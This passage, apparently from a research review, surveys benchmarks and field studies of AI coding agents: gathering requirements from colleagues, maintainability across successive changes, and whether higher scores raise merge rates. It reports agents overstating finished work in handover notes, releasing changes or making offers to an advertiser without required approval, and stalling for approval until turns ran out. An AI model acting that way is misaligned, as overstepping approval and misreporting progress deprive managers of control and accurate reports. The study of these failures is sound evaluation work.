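Claude Opus 5.5 obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. The work appears as cards on a project board, and when the model asked about a card, it sent its first question to the colleague responsible for that card 93% of the time. The 93% excludes cards it never asked about.

One cause was poor follow-up. Cornelißen reports that colleagues put off 450 of the model's questions and that it never returned to 153 of them. The model also failed to carry out requirements it knew, which accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement. Of the 826 requirements that the model reported as finished in its handover notes, 255 (31%) failed their tests, so a manager who relied on the notes would have greatly overestimated how much of the work was done.

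Other models failed at the first step, contacting colleagues. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, typically sent no messages and learned just under 2% of what its colleagues knew.

Missing information is probably easier to notice in SWE-CoWork than on the billing service. In SWE-CoWork, the agent knows from the start that its brief is incomplete, and a colleague is responsible for each card. On the billing service, the request for discounts looks complete, and no card mentions the partner's nightly check.

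### Colleagues who cannot answer, and decisions that belong to others

Even the right colleague may know only part of the answer. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) turns SWE-bench issues into 250 team tasks. Four or five agents each act for a different person, such as the developer, the reviewer or the code owner, and each has private notes and part of the authority to release the change. Teams of Claude Opus 4.7 completed the required steps in 88% to 100% of tasks in the simpler categories, but in only 38% of tasks that involved several components. In those tasks, a colleague's records often named only one of the files that had to change.

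In another set of runs, the agents whose approval was needed could not read their own records. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 waited for approval until they ran out of turns, while teams of GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V3.2 usually released the change without it. At the start-up, waiting like this would delay the discounts indefinitely, and releasing them without approval would defeat the purpose of asking for it.

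Following the process did not ensure a correct change either. For each of the three teams in those runs, 63% to 81% of the attempts that completed every step produced a patch that failed SWE-bench's tests. This may be partly because the agents saw only a reduced copy of each repository, with a median of four files and 116 lines, while the tests ran on the full project.

An agent may also learn a fact without having permission to act on it. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 100 simulated workdays of ordinary office work, none of it chosen for technical difficulty. In one, the agent manages a television schedule and must deal with an advertiser whose programme has lost its slot. In two of three attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra offered the advertiser a replacement before the sales manager had approved it. It tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the advertiser had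 already received it.

Across the models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical and 69.7% of those whose difficulty came from other people's roles and interests. More reasoning reduced failures to take required actions by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. In the billing case, an agent that found out about the partner's check might email the partner to propose a different rounding method. That would be sensible, but the start-up's managers should decide whether to make the offer.

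### Users who reveal requirements gradually

Some benchmarks simulate the person who makes the request instead of a whole company. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for 72 tasks in 42 repositories. The simulated user might begin with "Exported dates are one day early" or only "The export looks off", and may add a wrong theory about the cause. After each turn, the harness runs the tests. If the agent has asked a question, the user answers it; otherwise the user raises the most serious remaining problem. The user's way of speaking changes from turn to turn, following patterns in 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant.

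The best agent depended on how many turns the conversation lasted. Claude Fable 5.1 resolved the most tasks in one turn (31.9%), GPT-6 Astra had resolved the most by the eighth turn (81.9%), and Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between. A single-turn benchmark would therefore rank the agents wrongly for a team that works with them in conversation.

Wu and colleagues also give more credit for finishing early. If the limit is *K* turns and the agent succeeds after *k*, its score on the task is

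(*K* + 1 − *k*) / *K*

and it scores 0 if it never succeeds. A turn in which the agent doesn't edit any code counts as half a turn. With a limit of eight turns, these are the scores for three ways of handling an unclear request:

| What the agent does | Turns counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 1 | 100% |
| Asks, then makes the right change | 1.5 | 94% |
| Guesses wrongly, then corrects the change | 2 | 88% |

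Under the formula, asking scores only slightly better than guessing wrongly, because a wrong guess just adds one more turn. On the billing service, a wrong guess would result in payments being held for a night. The simulated user also has information about which tests have failed and can point to the problem, so an agent can improve without asking anything. At the start-up, nobody would have complained about the rounding until after the partner had held the payments.

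*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) compared three kinds of simulated user: one who makes precise corrections, one who makes vague requests and one who changes direction. On one bug in an astronomy library, an agent given the original issue made the correct one-line fix. Given vague requests, it also fixed the bug but rewrote so much that ten previously passing tests failed. This example is only illustrative, because the pilot had 11 tasks, used an old model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and found similar success rates for all three kinds of user.

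### Whether simulated people behave like real ones

All these results depend on language models simulating people. GPT-5.6 Terra simulates the colleagues in SWE-CoWork, and Cornelißen notes that the paper does not examine whether real colleagues would answer differently.

Evidence from elsewhere gives reason to doubt that simulated users can stand in for real colleagues. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which simulated users diverged from real developers and the choice of persona substantially changed agents' scores. Barres and colleagues cite two studies showing that changing only the simulator can change scores. The title of one, by Seshadri and colleagues (2026), describes simulated users as "unreliable proxies for human users". Such errors could make the work too easy, if a simulated colleague volunteers everything, or too hard, if it misunderstands a sensible question.

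Benchmark builders have tried to limit the problem. *SWE-Together* (2026) bases each simulated user on a recorded session and lets the user intervene only under conditions drawn from that session. This keeps the requests realistic, but the recording may not show how to answer a question the original agent never asked. Barres and colleagues discard any run in which the scripted events did not happen as written. They also had 54 professionals work through the simulated days, partly to judge whether the days were realistic and fair. That is better evidence than the coding benchmarks offer, but it concerns office work.

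Even a simulated colleague that played its part perfectly would also differ from a real one in that it can pass on a requirement because the benchmark's builders have already put it into words. The engineer at the start-up may never have put the requirement into words, and may not connect a question about discounts with the partner's program. Naur would have expected some of what that engineer knows to be impossible to write down.

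### Newcomers and maintainers as human baselines

People also do worse on a system they don't know. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repositories' maintainers to fix the issues in a small set of METR's internal pull requests. The agents' success rates were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted but consistent with the contractors' times.

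The comparison matters because METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. If *h* is the agent's horizon and *t* is the time a person needs for the task, METR's model gives the chance of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of ten hours and β is 1. A change that takes a maintainer two hours would then take a contractor between 10 and 36 hours.

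| Whose time is used for *t* | Time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | 2 hours | 83% |
| Contractor, 5 times slower | 10 hours | 50% |
| Contractor, 18 times slower | 36 hours | 22% |

METR calculates horizons from the times of skilled people with no previous knowledge of the task, so the contractor's time is the right comparison. A manager who takes "the agent can do ten-hour tasks" to mean tasks that take the company's own engineers ten hours will expect far too much.

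The ratio comes from few tasks at one organisation, and the agents tested are long out of date. It measures speed, not the quality of the changes. The contractors must have spent some of their extra time finding their way around the code, which current agents do much faster than people. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those that required seeking out information, but improved about as fast on these as on the others. Agents may therefore have narrowed the gap with the maintainers since then, but only a new comparison would show by how much.

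The right baseline depends on who would otherwise do the work. If the start-up would hire a contractor to add discounts, it should compare the agent with a contractor, who might well have made the same rounding mistake. If the engineer who knows the partner is available, it should compare the agent with that engineer. In either case, the person and the agent should be able to question the same colleagues.

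SWE-CoWork has no human baseline of either kind. Barres and colleagues list it among the benchmarks closest to theirs, which is the only one of the group with reported scores for people in the agent's place. Their average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion. Few engineers who had just joined a company could collect requirements from six colleagues and write 3,000 correct lines of code in eight hours, but without a human comparison, completing 8% of such assignments can look like a failure to do ordinary work.

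## Series of changes to the same system

Suppose the start-up asks for credit notes, which refund part of an invoice, the day after the discount change, before anybody knows why the partner is holding payments. An agent would probably look at how the service taxes invoices, find that it now rounds once per invoice, and do the same for credit notes, repeating the first mistake in a second kind of document.

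A benchmark made from the start-up's history would miss this. Before the credit-note task, the harness would restore the engineer's version of the discount code, which rounds by line, so the agent's mistake would make it fail one task but wouldn't affect later ones.

### Restoring the code or continuing from it

SWE-bench and most of its successors restore the developers' code before every task. All agents then start from the same code, and a failure on one task can't affect the next. A benchmark can instead let the agent continue from its own code, as it would in a company that merges its changes. A low score on the fifth change is then hard to interpret, because that change may have been difficult or the agent may have left the code in a bad state after its first four changes. EvoCode-Bench has this problem in its series of requests.

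Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, ran both designs on the same tasks. They built 100 series of three changes from the histories of 50 public Python projects. The agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own. Each task began in a fresh session, so the agent kept no memory of its earlier work.

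To make sure that the series were fair, Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' patches in order. They kept a series only if the tests for earlier changes still passed after each patch, except where the developers had deliberately changed the behaviour. If an earlier test fails during the evaluation, the agent's code is therefore responsible. There are two measures of success:

- The Task Resolution Rate is the share of changes after which the hidden tests for that change pass.
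- The Event Resolve Rate is the share after which those tests and the tests for all earlier changes in the series pass.

If the credit notes work but discounts are still wrong, the credit-note change passes on the first measure and fails on the second.

Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, attempted the tasks with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of later changes. When agents built on their own code, the Task Resolution Rate was 5.6 percentage points lower (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and the Event Resolve Rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. Both rates fell for all ten combinations of system and model.

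Chance differences between runs don't explain this. On the first change, where both runs started from the same code, the difference was only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction. The loss in task resolution also grew, from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

### Failures that the next task inherits

Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's own code passed all the earlier tests when the new task began.

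| Agent's code at the start of the task | Pairs | Event Resolve Rate from developers' code | Event Resolve Rate from agent's code | Change in Task Resolution Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

The whole loss in the Event Resolve Rate comes from the first row. Part of the loss follows from the rate's definition, because an agent that inherits a failing test has to repair the old fault as well as make the new change, even though nobody asked it to repair the fault and it couldn't see the test. But the agents also completed the new task itself less often.

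One example is python_unidiff, a library that reads patch files. The first task was to add a function that reads a patch from text. Claude Code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text. The agent did this correctly when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied its earlier line-splitting and failed again.

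Some of the inherited failures may be due more to the tests than to the code. In 26% of cases, they involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, which can happen when a test expects the developers' interface. But where the code ran and gave wrong results, agents still completed the new task 4.4 percentage points less often.

When the inherited code passed every earlier test, Pan and colleagues found no measurable handicap. After they also removed the few tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved, the difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agent's code (interval −0.5 to +6.1), which leaves room for only a tiny handicap on the Event Resolve Rate. For the new task alone, the interval extends to a loss of 3.8 points, so a modest handicap is still possible.

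Bad design also had little chance to accumulate in the study. Half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, the developers' typical patch changed 17 lines in one file, and an agent built on at most two of its own earlier changes. The results could be different at a company that has merged hundreds of changes written by agents.

In one worked case, an agent's code passed its tests but led to failures on a later task. The agent had to make parse_crontab, a scheduling library, run on Python 3. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. But code that the project added later relied on the file-wide definitions, and the agent's version failed 8 of the 10 tests on the third task. It isn't clear how that code reached the agent's version, since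 the protocol leaves out commits between tasks. The same thing could still easily happen wherever people and agents edit the same files.

### A handicap despite passing tests

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent-written code was a handicap for later changes even when it passed the existing tests. They took tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and deleted the bodies of functions relevant to each issue. An agent rewrote the functions from a description. The rewritten code had to pass the tests of existing behaviour and leave the issue unfixed. The agent then tried to fix the issue twice, once starting from the rewritten code and once from the original human code.

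Agents did worse on the agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 454 cases, an agent succeeded with only one of the two versions of the code, and in 64.3% of those cases it was the human-written version.

One predictor of which version would succeed was whether the agent had changed how the first-step code handled bad input or errors, for example by returning a default value where the original raised an error. With such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. But these changes can't be the main cause, because when Patel and colleagues had a language model trace failures back to them, it found a direct connection in only about a fifth of the cases. Differences in the length and complexity of the first-step code did not predict which version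 would succeed.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if code can pass the earlier tests and still behave differently. Existing tests may never give a function bad input, so an agent can change how the function handles it without failing any of them, and the change may matter only in the next task. Other differences could also contribute to the disagreement. The tasks from SWE-Bench Pro were larger than those of Pan and colleagues, and the models were older. Patel and colleagues also discarded rewritten code that happened to fix the issue already, which removed some cases favourable to the agents. Neither study found that ordinary measures of untidy code predicted later failures.

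### Erosion and verbosity

Agents' code becomes untidier as they extend it. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build 36 programs from an empty workspace, each in three to eight stages (196 in total). At each stage the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous stage. The specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it in later stages.

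Their first measure, structural erosion, captures how much of a program's complexity is in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which rises by one with each simple branch. Each function *f* has a mass:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*)

Erosion = Σ mass(*f*) over functions with CC above 10 / Σ mass(*f*) over all functions

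Suppose the billing service had only three functions, and an agent added discounts by inserting more branches into the largest. The figures are invented.

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `make_invoice` before the change | 10 | 36 | 60 |
| `make_invoice` after the change | 12 | 49 | 84 |
| `apply_rate` | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| `round_line` | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Before the change, no function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. Afterwards, it is 84 / (84 + 24 + 4) = 0.75. In a small program, one function crossing the threshold can change erosion greatly.

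The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, with each line counted once. If 30 of 200 lines match a pattern and 20 are duplicates, with 10 lines in both groups, verbosity is 40/200, or 0.20.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Across all stages, erosion averaged 0.68 and verbosity 0.44 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 public Python repositories. Erosion also rose over time in the repositories, but in only 53% of cases.

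The comparison with human code is rough. The agents were writing new command-line tools and web services, whereas many of the repositories were established projects. A stage that adds a whole feature is also a bigger step than a typical commit, so agents' code would change more per step even if agents wrote as people do. Orlanski and colleagues based some of the verbosity measure's patterns on verbose code they had observed, so the measure may detect agents' bad habits better than people's.

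These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, because SlopCodeBench measures what the code looks like, while they measured whether the next agent succeeds. Success rates fall in SlopCodeBench's later stages, but it's unclear whether erosion is the cause, because those stages also have more requirements to preserve and no agent attempts them from a cleaner version of the same program. One way to find out would be to stop halfway, have somebody tidy the code without changing its behaviour, and let agents continue from both versions. Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment with clean and messy repositories suggests that the effect on success would be small, but they didn't test a program that agents had extended over many stages.

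Instructions can make the code tidier by these measures without making it more correct. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of habits to avoid, the average erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test, old and new, also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Newer models have improved the success rate only slightly. GPT-6 Astra has the best score on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, passing every test in 16.3% of stages. It passes the tests for the new feature in 31.6% of stages, but in about half of those it fails tests from earlier stages. Claude Fable 5.1 has lower erosion (0.47 against 0.56) but passes every test in only 13.3% of stages.

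### A whole release as one task

Another way to test sustained work is to make a single task much larger. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) turns 48 releases of seven public Python projects into tasks. The agent receives one version of the project and the release notes for the next, usually with the text of the linked issues and pull requests, and has to make all the changes. On average, the developers' patch for a task edits 21 files, and 874 tests check the agent's result.

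The benchmark tests whether an agent can coordinate many changes at once, which becomes harder as their number grows. Releases that no configuration completed combined about 15 pull requests on average, while the easiest group averaged fewer than two. The harness grades only the final code, and the agent never returns to its own work in a later session, so this is not a series in the sense of the previous experiments.

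Because an agent fails a task if even one test among hundreds fails, Le and colleagues also report a Fix Rate, the share of the tests for the requested changes that now pass. The rate is zero if the agent has broken any existing test. For example, an agent that makes nine of ten such tests pass scores 90% if it breaks nothing, but breaking one existing test would reduce its score to 0%, even if all ten pass.

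GPT-5, an early model in the comparison, completed 20.8% of the releases in the SWE-agent scaffold, compared with 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified. In the revised results, GPT-5.4 completed 25.0%. Le and colleagues call this the best result, but their own table lists GLM-4.7 at 39.6% (19 releases) in SWE-agent and only 4.2% (2 releases) in OpenHands. Because the scaffold affects the scores so much and there are so few tasks, the scores are of little use for deciding which model a company should choose. They also predate the current generation of models.

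### What happens after a merge

Public projects provide evidence about agents' changes in real use. Kraishan (2026, *Not All Agents Are Equal*) collected 33,596 pull requests by five agents and 4,027 by people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. For each merged change, Kraishan searched the next 90 days of commits to the file it edited most and counted follow-up edits and commits whose messages indicated a revert.

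| Author | Median lines changed | Share merged | Reversion rate after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 65% | 11.4% |
| People | 52 | 76% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 54% | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Claude Code's changes needed the fewest follow-up commits for their size, with a median of 0.5 per 100 changed lines compared with 5.3 for people. But its pull requests were almost ten times as long as people's, which would produce about the same gap even if both needed the same number of follow-up commits.

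The human comparison group comes from 810 repositories where agents were also active. Fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests come from those repositories, but the reversion rates appear to cover all the agents' pull requests. Codex alone has 17,756 changes in that analysis, more than all five agents together opened in the 810 repositories. Some of the differences in reversion rates could therefore be due to differences between projects. A reversion in the same file may also undo somebody else's change.

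The choice of tasks could matter even more, because people decide which work to give an agent. Suppose maintainers revert 2% of routine changes and 20% of risky ones, whoever wrote them. If 80% of an agent's changes are routine but only half of people's are, the agent's reversion rate will be 5.6% and people's will be 11%. This difference is close to the gap between Codex and people, even though the example assumes no difference in the quality of their work. Review also filters which changes are counted, since maintainers had turned away more than half of Copilot's pull requests before the 90 days began.

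Kraishan acknowledges the task selection problem and concludes that the feared build-up of maintenance work has not appeared on these measures within 90 days. That conclusion is fair for agents of that period on the work people chose to give them. At the start-up, somebody would probably revert the discount change within days, after the partner held payments, but a duplicate of `round_line` could go unnoticed for far longer than 90 days.

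## Whether higher scores lead to more finished work

Kraishan's reversion rates compare agents that different people used for different work, so they can't show whether agents with higher benchmark scores finish more work. A proper test of predictive validity would keep the people and the kind of work the same and vary only the agent. The start-up could assign each request for the billing service at random to one of several agents, hide the agent's name from the engineer who reviews the change, and count the changes that still run without repair three months later.

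It is also often unclear what a score should predict, because many benchmark builders don't say what their benchmarks measure. Berndt and colleagues found such a statement for only two of eight current coding benchmarks, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual. They inferred labels for the other six from the tasks, such as "software development capability" for SWE-Bench Pro. If higher scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not lead to more finished work, that would be strong evidence against it as a test of software development in general, but much weaker evidence against it as a test of fixing difficult, well-described issues. Narrower claims are hard to check too, because only two of the seven benchmarks whose task data the team examined give the difficulty of each task.

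### How a noisy outcome hides a real relation

Even a benchmark that predicts well can look useless if the outcome is noisy. Over three months, one agent might happen to get several requests that touch the tax calculation and another might get none, so their results would differ even if the agents were equally good. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation between agents that comes from real differences and not from chance. A standard formula in the theory of testing shows how unreliability weakens a correlation:

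observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the outcomes)

Suppose the true correlation between benchmark scores and results on the billing service is 0.8. The benchmark has hundreds of tasks and a reliability of 0.9, but each agent makes only a few changes to the service, so the results have a reliability of 0.4. The start-up should then expect to observe a correlation of

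0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. From a correlation of 0.48, the start-up would conclude that scores account for 23% of the differences in results, when the true figure is 64%. With only ten agents, the 95% interval around 0.48 would run from about −0.2 to 0.85, so the start-up couldn't rule out that the scores were unrelated to the results. Giving each agent four times as many changes would raise the reliability of the results to about 0.73 and the expected correlation to 0.65.

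The formula doesn't explain every weak correlation, because a benchmark that measures the wrong thing would also produce one. To distinguish between these causes, the start-up would have to measure how reliable its results are. It could, for example, split each agent's changes at random into two halves and check whether the agents that do well on one half also do well on the other.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

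*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses a natural experiment in which a model became unavailable to all customers at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off access until 1 July, and most of the model's users went back to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8's 69.2% (95% interval for the difference, 6.4 to 15.2).

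Claude Code can credit the model in a line added to the pull request. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who used Fable 5 on public projects during its first three days, and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 in the same weeks and never credited Fable 5. The outcome was the merge rate, defined as the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

Comparing the 297 developers' merge rates with and without Fable 5 would not be enough, because something else might have changed in those weeks, such as a public holiday or a slowdown in Anthropic's service. Hua therefore subtracted the change among the other developers, a method called difference-in-differences. With invented figures:

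| Developers | Fable 5 available | Fable 5 suspended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users | 94% | 92% | 2 points |
| Opus 4.8 users | 93% | 92% | 1 point |

The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 would be 2 − 1 = 1 point. The actual calculation works on individual pull requests:

Y = α + γ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + error

Y is 1 if the developer's pull request was merged within seven days and 0 otherwise. Each developer has a separate α, which accounts for lasting differences between people, and each day has a separate γ, which accounts for changes that affect everybody. P₀ marks the Fable 5 users' pull requests from before the release, P₁ those from the three days of access, and P₃ those from the two weeks after access returned. The suspension is the baseline, so the effect of access is the average of β₁ and β₃.

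The effect of having access to Fable 5 was 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The group with access did not use the model for everything. It appeared in 82% of their credited pull requests in the first three days, under 1% during the suspension and 27% afterwards. Adjusting for this partial use raises the estimate to 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5 (interval −2.6 to +8.0).

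The method assumes that, without the suspension, merge rates in the two groups would have moved together. Hua checked this by comparing the weeks before the release with the suspension, two periods when neither group had Fable 5. The difference should have been close to zero. It was −2.6 points (interval −6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure. The data are also sparse. Of the 253 Fable 5 users who opened pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened one that credited Claude, and nobody can tell which agent, if any, wrote the other pull requests. When Hua repeated the analysis on all the developers' pull requests, the effect was 0.5 points, but Fable 5 appeared in so few of these that any real effect would have been diluted.

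### Five model upgrades

Hua also compared 15,442 pull requests by 1,208 developers from the week before and the week after each developer moved to a newer Claude model. The gains in the table come from Anthropic's reported scores.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro, in points | Change in merge rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
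| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| All five combined | | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

The combined figure is much more precise than the result for the suspension, but about 85% of its weight falls on the upgrades from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 and from Opus 4.8 to 5, because more precise estimates receive more weight. The combined figure is also weaker evidence of cause, because the developers chose when to switch. Some of the fall was unrelated to the new models. A fault in Claude Code affected both Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the week after the first upgrade, and developers who did not switch also merged slightly less after most releases. Compared with those developers, the change was −1.1 points (interval −3.1 to +0.9).

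Among developers who switched, the number of pull requests merged per week rose by 2.4% relative to those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. The data therefore don't rule out a 10% increase, which a company would value.

### What a merge meant

These developers had little room to improve their merge rate. In the week before the upgrades, they merged 95% of their pull requests within seven days, so even a perfect model could have added only 5 percentage points. In the suspension analysis, the rate was about 92%. An effect of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, would mean that Fable 5 led developers to merge about half of the pull requests that would otherwise have gone unmerged. The suspension alone therefore can't rule out a large effect on the few pull requests that the model could have affected.

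Another of Hua's results makes this explanation less convincing. The share of pull requests merged within an hour started at about three-quarters, so it had plenty of room to rise, but it did not change after the upgrades (0.0 points, interval −1.9 to +1.8).

A more serious problem is that developers usually merged their own pull requests. In a sample of 2,019, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. About two-thirds of the developers' pull requests were in their own repositories. The typical pull request waited less than half an hour to be merged. METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, whereas these developers rejected almost nothing. If an engineer at the start-up had merged the agent's discount change as soon as the tests passed, the change would have counted as a success.

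Hua looked for changes that developers later withdrew, and found 17 among 5,878 merged pull requests (0.3%). The search covered only later pull requests with "revert" in the title, so it would have missed, for example, a rounding error that an engineer repaired in an ordinary bug fix.

When people merge most flawed changes along with the sound ones, a real improvement barely raises the merge rate. If people merge 98% of sound changes and 80% of flawed ones, a new model that raises the share of sound changes from 70% to 80% raises the merge rate only from 92.6% to 94.4%.

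- Old model: 0.98 × 70% + 0.80 × 30% = 92.6% merged.
- New model: 0.98 × 80% + 0.80 × 20% = 94.4% merged.

A ten-point improvement in the work adds only 1.8 points to the merge rate. This increase is well inside the interval for the suspension but outside the interval for the combined upgrades. If the authors merged 95% of flawed changes, the increase would be 0.3 points, which neither analysis could reliably detect.

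Hua attributes the flat merge rate to developers mostly giving agents work that the older model could already do. Hua cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic. Most gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, and more than half could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. If Hua is right, the difficult tasks that separate the models on SWE-Bench Pro are rare in the work developers give agents. The merge rate would also stay flat if developers gave the better model harder tasks. Hua found no sign of this in the length of the descriptions, the number of files they mention or the share of new features, but these are rough indicators of difficulty.

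The faults in SWE-Bench Pro are another possible reason. Hua's data can't distinguish between these explanations, but they have much the same implication for somebody deciding whether to upgrade. Developers who move to a model that scores 5 to 18 points higher should not expect to merge noticeably more of the work they already give to agents. The results don't show that the models are equally good at harder work, that a strict reviewer would see no difference, or that the newer model saves no time. Hua acknowledges the last two limits, but merge rates can't fully support the paper's title.

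The same two models did differ, however, in a test with fixed tasks and a stricter standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects. A project counts as automated only if the agent's work is judged at least as good as a professional's. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, Fable 5 met this standard on 16.1% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%. Few of the projects are software, so the result can't be compared directly with Hua's, but it does show that models people rate the same on their own routine work can differ considerably when someone else judges them on difficult work.

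### Developers' time with and without AI

A merge rate also leaves out how long a change takes. If a developer needs twenty minutes with one model and an hour with another, each change still counts as one merged pull request. The best-known trial to measure time compared working with AI to working without it, so it can't show whether higher benchmark scores matter, but its participants did work on existing systems.

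For this trial, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025. They listed 246 tasks in projects they already worked on, such as jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (interval 2% to 39%). The developers mainly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is not a guide to current agents.

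*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. METR (2025) considered this misjudgement a more robust finding than the slowdown itself, so it may be of more lasting interest.

METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). The estimates for the returning developers imply that a task taking two hours without AI would have taken them about 143 minutes with AI in the first trial and 98 minutes in the second.

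METR does not trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks, where AI saves the most time, lowers the measured speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they ran several agents at once. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates but regards them as very weak evidence of its size.

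Surveys are easier to run than trials, but they are subject to the misjudgement that the first trial revealed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Faster work by one person can also create more work for others. Michels and colleagues cite figures from the vendor Faros AI showing that, among 22,000 developers, completed tasks rose by 33.7%, bugs per developer by 54% and review time by 441%. The data are observational, so other changes at the companies may account for some of the increases. They are still a reason not to treat completed tasks as finished work.

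### Whether the gains are smaller on existing code

Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI saves time on new code but saves less, or even adds time, on mature code. This would explain why GitHub's early trial found a speedup and METR's first trial found a slowdown. In GitHub's trial, 95 developers each wrote a small web server, and its assistant Copilot made them 55.8% faster. But the two trials also differed in the models, the length of the tasks and the developers' experience. Michels and colleagues acknowledge that none of the studies in the review compares productivity by the age of the codebase. They also misread METR's later figure of 18% less time as a continuing slowdown, which makes the evidence on mature code look worse than it is.

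METR's second study weakly suggests the opposite. The returning developers worked on established projects and had a larger estimated time saving than the new recruits, whose projects included smaller, newer and less mature ones. The difference of 14 points has a margin of error of roughly 26, so it could easily be due to chance. The groups also contained different people, and the missing tasks make both estimates less reliable.

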